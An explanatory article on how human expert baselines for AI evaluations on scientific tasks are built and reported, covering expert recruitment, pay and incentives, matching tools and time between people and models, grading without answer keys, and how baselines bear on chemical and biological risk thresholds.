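# Human expert baselines for evaluating AI on scientific tasks: recruitment, blinding, uncertainty ratings and rules on AI assistance

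## What is a human expert baseline, and what question does it answer?

A human expert baseline is the score domain experts get on the same tasks as an AI model, under stated conditions. Evaluators collect one because a model's score means little by itself. Sixty percent on a set of biology questions may be poor or remarkable, depending on what biologists score. Companies and governments rely on these comparisons when they assess whether a model can do a scientist's work, help a scientist do it, or give a dangerous skill to someone without training.

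The result often reaches the public as the claim that the model beats experts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that models "have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the underlying scores, which come from two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and by 2025 the best models exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%. That percentage is relative to the experts' score, so in biology it means roughly 61% against 38%, not a lead of 60 percentage points. AISI adds a few lines below its headline that chemistry was still "fast catching up".

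Before a line like that means anything, a reader needs to know at least:

- Which experts took part. AISI counted PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", and its example of an equivalent is four or more years in biosecurity policy, which is rather different from four years at a bench.
- Which inputs they worked from. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with pathogens. A score of 31% beats the median expert biologist, but each biologist answered only questions from their own specialty, while the model faced the whole set. If anything, that favours the biologists.
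- Which tools they had. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, ask that people and machines get the same instructions, response format and external tools. (Their people are a representative sample of adults with secondary schooling, so theirs is a human baseline without the experts.)
- How much time they had. On AI research tasks in early 2025, agents did better than human experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).
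- Who or what graded the answers, which matters most where no answer key exists.

Evaluators often leave these facts out. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Forty-nine had a human baseline, 47 of those gave a number, and only one stated a time limit. These are not science benchmarks, so the count is only weak evidence about scientific tasks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It covers nearly the whole list, plus how the evaluator recruited and motivated the participants and how the human test differed from the model's.

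### Four jobs for experts

Experts do four jobs in an AI evaluation. They write tasks, along with the answer or marking scheme. They review tasks that other people wrote. They do the tasks as baseline participants, so that the evaluator can compare their results with the model's. They also grade what people or models produced. Only the third job produces a baseline, so a study can employ hundreds of experts without having one.

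*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes such a study. OpenAI's benchmark has 750 life-science research tasks. Every writer had a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry, and the outside reviewers averaged 12 years in their fields.

| Job | What the expert produces | In LifeSciBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A prompt, supporting files and a marking scheme | 173 scientists |
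| Reviewing | A verdict on whether the task is sound and realistic | 453 other scientists, on top of earlier rounds of review |
| Doing the tasks | An answer that a grader scores like the model's | Nobody |
| Grading | Scores for answers | An automated grader; experts re-scored a sample |

Neither the paper nor OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives a human score. The best model, GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks, where a pass means at least 70% of the marks. Without a human score, readers cannot tell whether a working biologist would pass 20% or 80% of the tasks.

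Neither the reviewers nor the writers can fill that gap. Nearly all the reviewers agreed that the tasks were realistic, but recognising a good question is easier than answering it. The writers knew the answers and could revise as often as they liked. A marking scheme has 25 criteria on average, and a competent biologist replying to a colleague might skip several as too obvious to mention. Of the 171 tasks that no model passed, some may be very hard, and some may have marking schemes that only their own writer would satisfy. Having a few biologists who had not seen them before attempt these tasks would help to tell which.

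Liu and colleagues never claim a comparison with scientists, though a reader who sees 626 experts might wrongly assume one. McCaslin and colleagues, whose standard covers a narrower class of tests, accept a missing baseline if the evaluator shows that one would be infeasible (because of cost, law or safety) or uninformative (for example, because models are already far ahead). The evaluator must then offer another point of comparison, usually other models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can make each new model look unremarkable beside the last, even as the absolute level of performance rises.

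### Ground truth, reference output and baseline score

Ground truth is the answer the evaluator treats as correct. A reference output is the answer, plan or text that a baseline participant produces. The baseline score is the score the grader gives those outputs.

*SciΠvot* (2026) has all three. Its cases come from research projects in which a senior researcher corrected a plan. Each participant reads the project record and picks one of two plans. The senior researcher's correction is the ground truth, the picks of 13 PhD students and postdocs are the reference outputs, and the baseline score is 73.4%, or 182 of 248 cases. None of the 13 had worked on the projects, so none was recalling an answer. However, they could ask an AI assistant to explain the record, so the score does not measure how well people do without AI help.

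Ground truth of that kind is still one person's judgement, so a participant who disagrees with the senior researcher loses the point even if the participant is right. Using a measurement as the ground truth avoids this. In *SciPredict*, models predict the outcomes of physics, biology and chemistry experiments reported in papers published after March 2025. The experimental result determines the correct answer, even if every expert on a panel predicted otherwise.

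Using one of the three in place of another leads to mistaken comparisons. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) uses the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence, as ground truth for more than 9,000 questions. The best AI agent scored 0.337 on a scale where 1 means that everything it wrote agrees with the review and that it covered every point in the review's conclusions. The Cochrane authors get full marks for coverage only because the answer key is their own text. A second team of specialists, with the same question and search tools, would write something slightly different and score below 1. A human expert baseline would measure that team's score, which is the right one to compare with the agent's 0.337.

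*ResearchGym* (2026) uses the term "human baselines" for results taken from published papers, and it divides the agent's score by the best published one. Nobody did the tasks under the agent's conditions. Published results are also selected for success, since failed work seldom becomes a paper. They make a useful target, but they do not show what a researcher would achieve with the agent's budget. *TasteVal* (2026), which evaluates research judgement in AI, has a human baseline in the full sense. Its 24 participants had directly relevant experience, and at least two attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding agent as the models. The baseline counts only the best human attempt per task, so it is harder to beat than the average attempt.

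### When nobody has the answer

A lot of scientific work has no answer key. Several protocols may work for one experiment, and a research idea is neither right nor wrong when someone first proposes it. Evaluators then have to rely on graders to judge the outputs, so the results depend partly on the graders.

In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe how AISI handles this. A model writes step-by-step instructions, for instance for altering the chloroplast genome of a petunia. A second model grades them from 0 to 10 against a rubric that experts wrote, and a score below 5 means that an essential component is missing. In the petunia task, human experts re-marked a small sample of the plans that the automated grader had passed, and downgraded more than 70% of them. The experts kept closely to the rubric, which required the plan to name its vector (the DNA that carries the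 new gene in), while the automated grader had often accepted generic ones.

The petunia scores don't show whether the grader would have been as lenient with a protocol written by a plant biologist, and Pencharz and colleagues list an expert baseline among the things that would make their results easier to interpret. When outputs are judged, the baseline must also show how high a competent person scores under that particular grader, because the scores have no other reference point. Adding a baseline creates a new difficulty, since a grader who can tell the human text from the machine's may favour one of them. Blinding, which here means keeping graders ignorant of who wrote what, is meant to prevent this.

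A written key reduces the room for judgement but does not remove it. Two experts who checked agents' conclusions for Jung and colleagues agreed on 69% of the correctness labels and 83% of the coverage labels.

Careful judgements can also be wrong about what matters. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes two studies in which graders rated a language model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts then carried out ideas from both sources, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. An evaluator who has only judgements should therefore take a measurement where practical. AISI has done this for some model-written protocols by trying them in a wet laboratory.

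### Three questions a baseline can answer

To test whether a model could replace an unaided expert, the evaluator compares the model alone with experts working without generative AI. The evaluator also has to state whether the experts may search the internet, which is a separate choice. AI use can be restricted for only part of a task. In *TasteVal*, the experts had an AI agent to write code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the comparison isolates their scientific judgement.

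To test whether a model adds to what an expert can do, a study compares people who have a named AI system (the aided condition) with people who don't. The difference is called uplift. The model's own score is not part of this comparison. A model that is worse than experts may still catch their mistakes, and a better one may add nothing if experts ignore it. Pencharz and colleagues call uplift studies the gold standard for measuring helpfulness, but also slow and expensive. AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This effect is large, but it was measured in novices, so it is weak evidence of how much a virologist would gain. The rules on AI use also change what any uplift figure measures.

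A human expert baseline can help determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold defined by expert skill. AI companies write safety policies under which certain capabilities trigger stronger safeguards, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three of them. OpenAI's lower biological threshold concerns helping novices make known threats, and its upper one includes enabling an expert to develop a new threat. The wording of a threshold therefore determines which humans the model is compared with, and a small change can alter the question a study must answer. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old version covered AI that can "significantly help" threat actors,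 and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Testing the old threshold requires an uplift study, while testing the new one requires a replacement study. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold.

Errors in the baseline also have more serious consequences here, and those consequences depend on the direction of the error. Experts with too little time or motivation produce a low baseline, which McCaslin and colleagues point out overstates the model's risk. Giving the model too few resources understates that risk. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing, raises the second concern. On an RNA design task, people had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour tool budget and a million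 tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people got 2 to 10 times the resources, but they still agree with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the threshold.

Beating experts on a question set also does not settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* shows that models clearly outperform expert baselines on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, whereas in early 2023 they mostly fell below them. Anterola and colleagues report that frontier models scored around 52% on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with about 22% for experts. Those tests cover knowledge and advice, but making a weapon also takes materials and hands-on skill.

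### An invented study of twelve chemists

An invented study illustrates these differences, and later sections change one of its conditions at a time. It has 40 tasks, each of which shows the spectrum of an unknown compound and asks what the compound is. Twelve chemists each do 10 tasks, and three chemists do each task, for a total of 120 attempts. The evaluator knows which compound produced each spectrum, so every answer is either right or wrong.

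In this invented study, the chemists are right on 66 of the 120 attempts (55%) when they can search the internet but not use generative AI. With an AI system, they are right 72% of the time. The model alone is right on 26 of the 40 tasks (65%).

For the replacement question, the model leads the unaided chemists by 10 points, before accounting for chance. For the addition question, AI raises the chemists' score by 17 points. Chemists with AI also beat the model alone by 7 points, so "the model beats chemists" and "chemists with AI beat the model" are both true of the same made-up data. These results can't be applied to a risk threshold until someone specifies which skill the threshold covers. Wording like "significantly help" points to the 17-point uplift, and "functionally substitute" to the 10-point lead. If the dangerous step is a synthesis at the bench, neither number is very relevant,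 because the study only tested reading spectra.

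## Who counts as an expert, and how are experts recruited?

Evaluators use several criteria to define an expert, and these do not always select the same people. Many start with a degree. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks with security implications, the evaluators recruited biologists with a PhD in a field such as molecular or computational biology, or equivalent industry experience. A doctorate is easy to verify, but it may be twenty years old and may have involved a different technique from the one the tasks require. The evaluators therefore also required a year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years in Python, and they checked résumés.

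Years of practice don't show how good someone became in their field, and an average can hide a wide spread. The 171 people tested in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) averaged 10.1 years in neuroscience, but they included 18 predoctoral students and 51 doctoral students as well as 43 faculty or other academic staff. Publications can help an evaluator find someone who has worked on a particular organism or method, but a paper with a dozen authors doesn't show which of them ran the instrument.

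A screening test measures skill more directly. Some benchmark builders already test the people who write their tasks. Candidates for *Xpertbench* (2026), which covers professional work in several fields, took an exam in their own domain and then completed a trial annotation or task-writing assignment. Candidates for *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), which covers jobs such as law and medicine, had an interview and then a paid assessment of one to two hours. These screens select people who are good at writing tasks, but a screen for baseline participants would have to test how well they do the tasks. If that screen closely resembles the benchmark, it selects people who score well on that kind of question, and their average no longer represents the profession.

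The narrowest criterion for expertise is recent work on the exact problem, and it can matter more than any credential. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, includes a comparison on five issues from an internal code repository. The repository's maintainers resolved them 5 to 18 times faster than skilled outside contractors. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and both got full marks. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution earned only a quarter of the marks.

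A biologist who has run the same assay for two years probably has a similar advantage over one who has only read about it, though five software issues are not much evidence about science. Which makes the better baseline depends on the decision. METR found that the models' success on these issues was roughly in line with its other results when task length was measured by the contractors' times, which suggests comparing a model with a capable newcomer. But a laboratory considering giving its specialist's work to a model needs the specialist's score.

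### Why a doctorate in the field can be a mismatch

A scientific task usually requires expertise in only a small part of a field. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests whether AI agents can use protein design software. Its 11 baseline participants had a PhD or at least five years of equivalent experience, and could use Unix and Python. The evaluators preferred people with hands-on experience of tools such as AlphaFold and ProteinMPNN, but only seven had it. One of the three tasks gave participants four hours to generate protein variants with ProteinMPNN, and some of the four without this experience may have spent part of that time learning the software. The evaluators rightly analysed performance by qualification level, but with groups of seven and four, this analysis can only detect a large difference.

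Evaluators try to avoid mismatches by mapping each participant's specialism to the subfields of the tasks, but apparent mismatches can remain. In *SciPredict*, whose baseline participants were separate from its task writers, the map lists zoology among the specialisms of the people assigned to optics, particle physics and quantum physics. It also lists "digital technologies applied to education" under catalysis. Some of these people may have the right background, such as a physicist who moved into zoology and named the newer field. Even so, fewer than a fifth of the participants were physicists, while physics made up a quarter of the tasks and had nine subfields. Mismatches may partly explain why the experts' accuracy was only about 20%.

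An alternative is to ask people how well they know each item. *RATE* (2026), which concerns matching papers to peer reviewers, describes topical overlap as a weak proxy for expertise. In that study, reviewers read each title and abstract and rated their own expertise on a five-level scale, from top expert to no expertise, with a description of each level. Baseline participants could rate their expertise on each task the same way before they start.

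Luo and colleagues used participants' ratings of their own expertise on each item to test whether closer expertise helps. Participants saw two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result, and chose the real one. Accuracy was 63.4% overall, and 66.2% when counting only answers from people in the top 20% of self-rated expertise for that item. This is a small gain on a test where guessing gets 50%. The language models averaged 81.4%, so better matching of this kind would not have changed the conclusion that they outperformed people. Participants rated their expertise after choosing, so a high rating may partly reflect how easy the item felt. I expect matching to matter more for tasks that need a tool or a technique than for guessing which way a result went.

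Under strict matching, as in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, every expert answers only questions from their own specialty, so the baseline measures the combined performance of a panel of specialists. Probably no single member would score as high on the whole test.

Suppose that near-field chemists replace 4 of the 12 experts in the invented study. They might be polymer chemists who last identified an unknown compound from its spectrum as students. The remaining eight experts get 44 of their 80 attempts right, or 55%. If the newcomers get 30% of their 40 attempts right, they add 12 correct answers. The baseline falls to 56 out of 120, or 47%, and the model's lead grows from 10 points to 18, although its answers haven't changed.

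The original 55% could have the same problem. If four of the first twelve chemists were near-field and scored 30%, they gave 12 of the 66 correct answers, and the other eight were right on 54 of 80 attempts, or 67.5%. The invented model's 65% would then be above the average for all twelve but below the average for the eight who do this work.

### Experts or a cross-section of adults?

Burnell and colleagues propose their representative sample of adults for a different purpose. They want to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence, so they want the sample to capture the full range of human ability. They require participants to have an upper secondary education because real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and sharpen through schooling. The evaluator then calculates what percentage of the sample a system outperforms on each of ten faculties,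 such as memory, attention and reasoning.

That sample suits a comparison of a system's general abilities with people's, but it is nearly useless for judging whether a system can do a chemist's job. Most adults have never interpreted a spectrum, so a model could outscore 99% of them on the invented study's tasks and still be worse than every working chemist. Chemists would also be the wrong sample for measuring the range of human memory, because they have all come through years of selective education.

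Many studies use people who are neither experts nor representative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 "fact checkers" from a pre-qualified pool on Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Recruiting from such a pool is quick, but the pool doesn't represent a profession or a population. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, has three groups of 12: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. Keeping the groups separate helps show how much background matters, though 12 people per group is very few.

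### How recruitment moves the score

Which eligible experts reply depends on how an evaluator advertises. Luo and colleagues recruited unpaid participants through social media and an email newsletter. These volunteers may be more confident than their colleagues, or just more curious about AI, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. The *ABC-Bench* evaluators monitored their participants through Upwork, a freelance marketplace where busy senior scientists are unlikely to look for work.

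Screening usually raises the baseline, and it can happen before or after the test. Luo and colleagues dropped 31 of their 202 recruits for failing simple check questions, never moving the rating sliders or admitting to cheating. They also dropped individual answers that took under five seconds or involved an abstract the person recognised. Such rules are fair if the evaluator sets them in advance and they don't depend on whether people answered the actual test questions correctly. Little published evidence shows how much screening changes scientists' scores.

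How tasks are assigned to experts can raise or lower the human score. Random assignment can lower it by giving some experts tasks outside their specialty. If experts choose their own tasks, they may pick the easy ones, which raises the human score and means it no longer covers the same mix of difficulty as the model's.

Pay varies widely. *TasteVal* estimated the cost of its experts' time at $119 an hour. *AwarenessBench* participants received $70 if their work passed quality checks, for a test that could take five hours, so they could earn as little as $14 an hour. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 per finished task with a five-hour limit, which works out to $40 an hour for someone who used all the time and $200 for someone who finished in one hour. A flat fee like this rewards finishing, but rechecking an answer lowers a participant's hourly pay.

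METR's experience suggests that such incentives can distort a baseline badly. Its contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. On a hard task, they could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, so it expected people to succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly eight hours. Instead, they reached that success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours. METR considers this figure artificially low and attributes many of the failures to the payment scheme. A model compared with these people would have looked much closer to human performance than it was.

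Bonuses for accuracy are common, and their measured effects are small. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI, found that 52 of 97 papers mentioned bonuses of some kind. Three experiments compared people with and without them:

- In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters working without AI were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that chance could explain.
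- In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a fixed bonus slightly lowered accuracy, from 64.3% to 63.2%. A bonus that depended on the difficulty of the item raised it to 65.3%.
- In *ChatBench* (2025), a pilot with bonuses had higher accuracy than one without in 19 of 27 comparisons. The researchers had worried that bonuses would tempt people to look up answers, but saw no sign of it.

None of these experiments tested scientists, and the tasks were short. A specialist working on a five-hour problem has far more opportunity to reduce their effort, so the effect could be larger. Still, the evidence suggests that what the whole payment scheme rewards matters more than whether it includes a bonus.

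*TasteVal* paid people to read up on their topic first, because preparation raises the baseline. Familiarity with the test also matters. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. A test with a tight time limit and no practice task would therefore partly measure how fast experts learn the interface.

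Attrition can raise a baseline without anyone noticing, because participants tend to abandon the tasks they find hardest. In the invented study, suppose the chemists gave up on 20 of the 54 attempts they would have got wrong. If the evaluator counts only finished attempts, the chemists score 66 out of 100 and appear to beat the model by one percentage point. Counting abandoned attempts as wrong restores the 55% score, but it penalizes people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a family emergency. The evaluator should report both figures, with the reasons people gave for stopping.

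### People who should not be in the sample

Twelve chemists from one laboratory have learned the same methods and probably share some gaps in knowledge. Their baseline will overestimate how well chemists in general perform if the laboratory specialises in the compounds on the test, and underestimate it if the laboratory never handles them. Because the twelve tend to miss the same items, their results also provide less information than those of twelve chemists from different laboratories would.

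Task writers raise the baseline even on tasks that a colleague wrote, because they know what the marking scheme tends to reward.

Members of the study team know how the scoring works and may care how the comparison turns out. METR excluded its own staff's attempts from the baseline for its longer tasks, where staff had often been checking that a task was possible. It did use employees for its shortest tasks, which take seconds, because its usual set-up for contractors added too much delay to the timing. That exception seems reasonable, but METR also discarded short tasks that more than one employee had failed, which partly explains the high human success rate on the remaining ones.

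### What STREAM asks a report to disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if the evaluator reports them. The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, has three criteria for a human baseline, each with a minimum requirement and a higher one for full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications, including the experts' specific domains and their education or experience | How the evaluator recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing everyone from one research group |
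| Scores | Summary statistics | Statistical uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluator motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems, such as signs of low effort |

McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state the experts' specific domains because "expert" can cover people whose knowledge has little to do with the threat. They ask for the number of participants because small samples give noisy baselines, and ideally the evaluator would calculate the necessary size beforehand. Without a measure of uncertainty, a reader can't tell a real gap between people and models from chance. Evaluators also often shorten or adapt a test for people, which makes the scores less comparable. The model report itself must include all of this, even if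 another organisation collected the baseline. However, STREAM only grades reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for openly describing a poor sample.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests, the model outscored the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

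One of those six comparisons also shows why evaluators should report any differences between the experts' test and the AI's. On a virology test, the experts had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to select only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on an early single-answer version of that test and 44% on the version that requires every correct option, so the format alone may change scores by as much as many of the reported gaps between experts and models.

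## What should the experts and the model both be given?

Most mismatches in how people and models are tested are harder to spot than the different answer formats on the virology test. A chemist and a model can be given the same question but different advice, papers, software, time limits and numbers of attempts. Any of these differences can affect the score, and readers may mistake the effect for a difference in ability.

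### Identical or equivalent?

Giving the experts and the model the same materials does not always make a comparison fair. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's two raw data files for one compound. One came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows a compound's hydrogen atoms as peaks, and the other from an instrument that separates a sample and measures the mass of its components. A chemist opens such files in the manufacturer's software, but Claude did not have that software and had to work out the second file's undocumented format before it could analyse the data.

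The materials can also favor the model. In the invented study, a chemist probably wants a plot of the spectrum to zoom in on, while a model may do better with a list of peak positions. If another chemist compiles that list by hand, that chemist has already decided which bumps are real peaks, so the model skips part of the task. It would be fairer to extract the peaks with software and give both the plot and the list to everyone.

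Time is harder to equalise, because a model can skim hundreds of abstracts in an hour and work through the night, while a specialist brings twenty years of experience. It is reasonable to keep the question, the information supplied, the required output and the scoring identical, since these define the task. The interface, software and working time are only means of doing the task, so they can be equivalent instead. What counts as equivalent depends on the decision the comparison will inform. A laboratory deciding whether an expert or a model should do a job may want to match costs, whereas a risk assessor may want to give each side as much time as it can use.

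### From the instructions to the rubric

The experts and the model should get the question in the same wording. Models usually also get a prompt that tells them how to go about the work, while experts tend to get one email. Only the model needs to know how to call a program, but if its prompt also explains which evidence to trust or what a good answer contains, the experts should get the same advice. They should also get a practice task, because developers often revise the model's prompt on trial questions until the answers improve, which is in effect practice for the model.

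The easiest way to match background reading is to write questions that don't require any. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of science problems from OpenAI, requires every olympiad-style question to supply all the variables, units and information that the answer uses. An expert with the right training could work from the page alone, and the models worked without browsing. The benchmark also has research problems, each meant to take a scientist at least three to five hours. It has no human baseline, but if someone collected one, a ban on searching would probably hurt the scientists more than the models on these problems, because scientists normally look things up and models have learned much of the literature in training. An evaluator could instead give the scientists and the models the same reading, or add a separate round with background knowledge, as SciPredict does.

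Access to tools can change the task. The invented study lets chemists search the internet, where some may find a published spectrum of the compound they were given. They would then be matching spectra, while a model without search would have to interpret the spectrum. The evaluator should either give both sides search or use compounds with no published spectra.

The closest equivalent of thinking time for a model is the amount of reasoning it may do before answering. More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on the olympiad questions from 67.5% to 77.1%, so a model, like a person, has no single score. Suppose the invented chemists scored 55% with 20 minutes per spectrum, and that with an hour they would get 12 more of the 120 attempts right. Their score would rise to 65%, the same as the model's, so the time limit would explain the whole 10-point gap.

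The number of attempts matters most when someone who knows the answer picks the best one. The invented model is right on 26 of 40 tasks when it answers once. If it answers each task three times and the evaluator counts any correct answer, it might get 31 (78%), but someone using it on an unknown compound couldn't tell which of the three answers to believe. Letting a model revise its own draft is different, because a chemist can also check an answer before submitting it. Wang and colleagues ran each olympiad question 20 times and averaged the results. The average estimates how well the model does on one try, so it suits a comparison with experts who answer once.

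The output format is easy to set in advance. The experts and the model can fill in the same form, such as the one-page template in the physics proposal study covered in the next section. Without a length limit, a model will often write more than a busy scientist would, and graders may take the extra material as a sign of knowledge.

The scoring rubric should normally be hidden from both the experts and the model, but this is only fair if the question makes clear what the answer must contain. One *FrontierScience* chemistry problem is about how changes to a family of dyes affect their electronic structure, aromaticity, spectra and reactivity. One of the rubric's ten points is for the compounds' electrochemistry, which is not mentioned in the question. A chemist could reasonably leave that out, while a model that covers every related topic would earn the point. The evaluator can prevent this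 by adding electrochemistry to the question or removing it from the rubric.

### Two studies of literature summaries

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a system for literature synthesis, which means answering a question by combining several papers. The system searches 45 million papers and writes an answer with citations. Twelve PhD students and postdocs wrote 108 questions in their own fields and answered them, taking 56 minutes on average. They could use search engines but not language models. Sixteen experts, including those twelve, then compared the human answers with the models', and nobody judged answers to their own questions.

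The graders preferred the answers of a small model trained for the task to the experts' answers 51% of the time, and those of OpenScholar running on GPT-4o 70% of the time. They preferred GPT-4o without search only 32% of the time. The last two systems used the same underlying model, so the difference came from OpenScholar's search tools and its steps for revising drafts. A claim that GPT-4o writes better or worse summaries than scientists means little unless it states which tools GPT-4o had.

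Length complicates the two favourable results. The small model's answers were 2.0 times as long as the experts', and the GPT-4o version's were 2.4 times as long. Graders spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little to follow up many citations but enough to notice that one answer covered more. To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the GPT-4o version's answers for 50 of the questions. The short versions averaged 333 words, close to the human average, and graders preferred them to the experts' answers or called a tie in 75% of cases. The full-length answers won or tied in 76.8% (the 70% figure counts only wins), so cutting the answers by more than half made almost no difference to graders' preferences.

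This is good evidence that the graders were not just rewarding length. It does not show how the model and the experts would have compared under a shared word limit, because a summary of a long answer keeps its best points, and the experts had no long draft to condense. Graders often wrote that both the short answers and the human answers needed more detail, so experts asked for 800 words might have done better too.

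These systems date from 2024, and current models would probably score higher. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. The University of Washington gives the same 51% preference rate for that version, but the word counts had changed. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* quotes averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the two systems and 424 for the experts, so the systems' answers were about 3.4 and 1.7 times as long as the experts'.

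Experts did better in a study of headache medicine. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked each of ten specialists to answer one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, with around ten references. The specialists could check their grammar with Grammarly, but could not use ChatGPT or AI literature tools. The models Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions. Each specialist then judged the four summaries for each of five questions that other specialists had answered.

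The expert's summary was the first choice in 26 of 50 evaluations, compared with about 12 expected from picking at random among the four summaries. The scores were closer. Experts and Sonnet tied on conciseness and were almost level on correctness. Experts led on usefulness by 8.14 to 7.34 out of 10, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. The model summaries date from early 2025, so this result is also about older systems.

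Several differences in the set-up could explain why experts won here and lost in OpenScholar:

- The headache specialists had an average of 21.9 years of experience since medical school, and each had published at least three reviews. The OpenScholar writers were much earlier in their careers.
- Evaluators of the headache summaries took off points for unnecessary or repeated material, while OpenScholar's graders scored coverage and had no separate score for conciseness.
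- The headache models worked from abstracts, but the specialists could read whole papers. Evaluators said they valued details from the body of a paper.
- The specialists could reword their question or choose another topic before the models saw it. They also knew that colleagues would judge what they wrote, which is a good reason to take care.

Some conditions favoured the models. Lozano and colleagues refined the models' prompts on three trial questions with help from a headache specialist, and told the models to include drug names, doses and routes of administration. The email giving the experts their task did not mention doses. One evaluator correctly identified the expert's summary but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges. This preference may reflect the instructions more than any difference in medical knowledge.

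With so many differences, the two studies do not show whether experts or models write better summaries. A study that gave senior specialists and models the same word limit, sources and list of required content would provide better evidence.

### Does unlimited access make the comparison fair?

Another way to avoid handicapping people is to remove restrictions on them. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, gave nine people who had or were studying for a PhD about a week to answer multiple-choice questions. Each answer was in the body of a recent biology paper but not its abstract. Participants could use any online tools and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and could earn $3 to $12 per question. The study compared them with PaperQA2, an AI system that searches for papers and extracts evidence from them.

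The people got 67.7% of all questions right and PaperQA2 got 66.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The claim of superhuman performance on these questions rests on precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. PaperQA2's precision was 85.2% and the people's was 73.8%. Both could reply that they had too little information. PaperQA2 did so on about 22% of questions, and the people's two scores imply that they did so on about 8%.

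That difference may come from the incentives. The study paid people to answer as many questions correctly as possible, so they had no reason to leave a question blank when a guess might be right. Guessing raises accuracy a little and lowers precision. If a wrong answer had cost them money, they would probably have declined more often, and the gap in precision might have shrunk. The experts had ample time and access, but the evaluator also needs to tell people which score counts.

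Skarlinski and colleagues also compared existing Wikipedia articles about genes with articles that a version of PaperQA2 wrote. The AI articles were longer, at 1,219 words against 890. Graders judged individual statements instead of whole articles, which is a good way to keep length from swaying them. Of the AI statements, 13.5% had a citation that did not support them, against 24.9% for Wikipedia. However, Wikipedia's volunteers did not work under the study's conditions, and a paid geneticist with a week and the same instructions might do better than either.

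### A 40% hit rate against 3.7%

The same difficulty arises with a more recent and much more impressive result. Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Against a target called RBX1, 40% of the designs from one campaign attached in laboratory tests, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an open competition on the same target. The testing company Adaptyv Bio measured both sets, which removes one common source of unfairness, but the conditions under which the people and the model produced their designs are much harder to compare.

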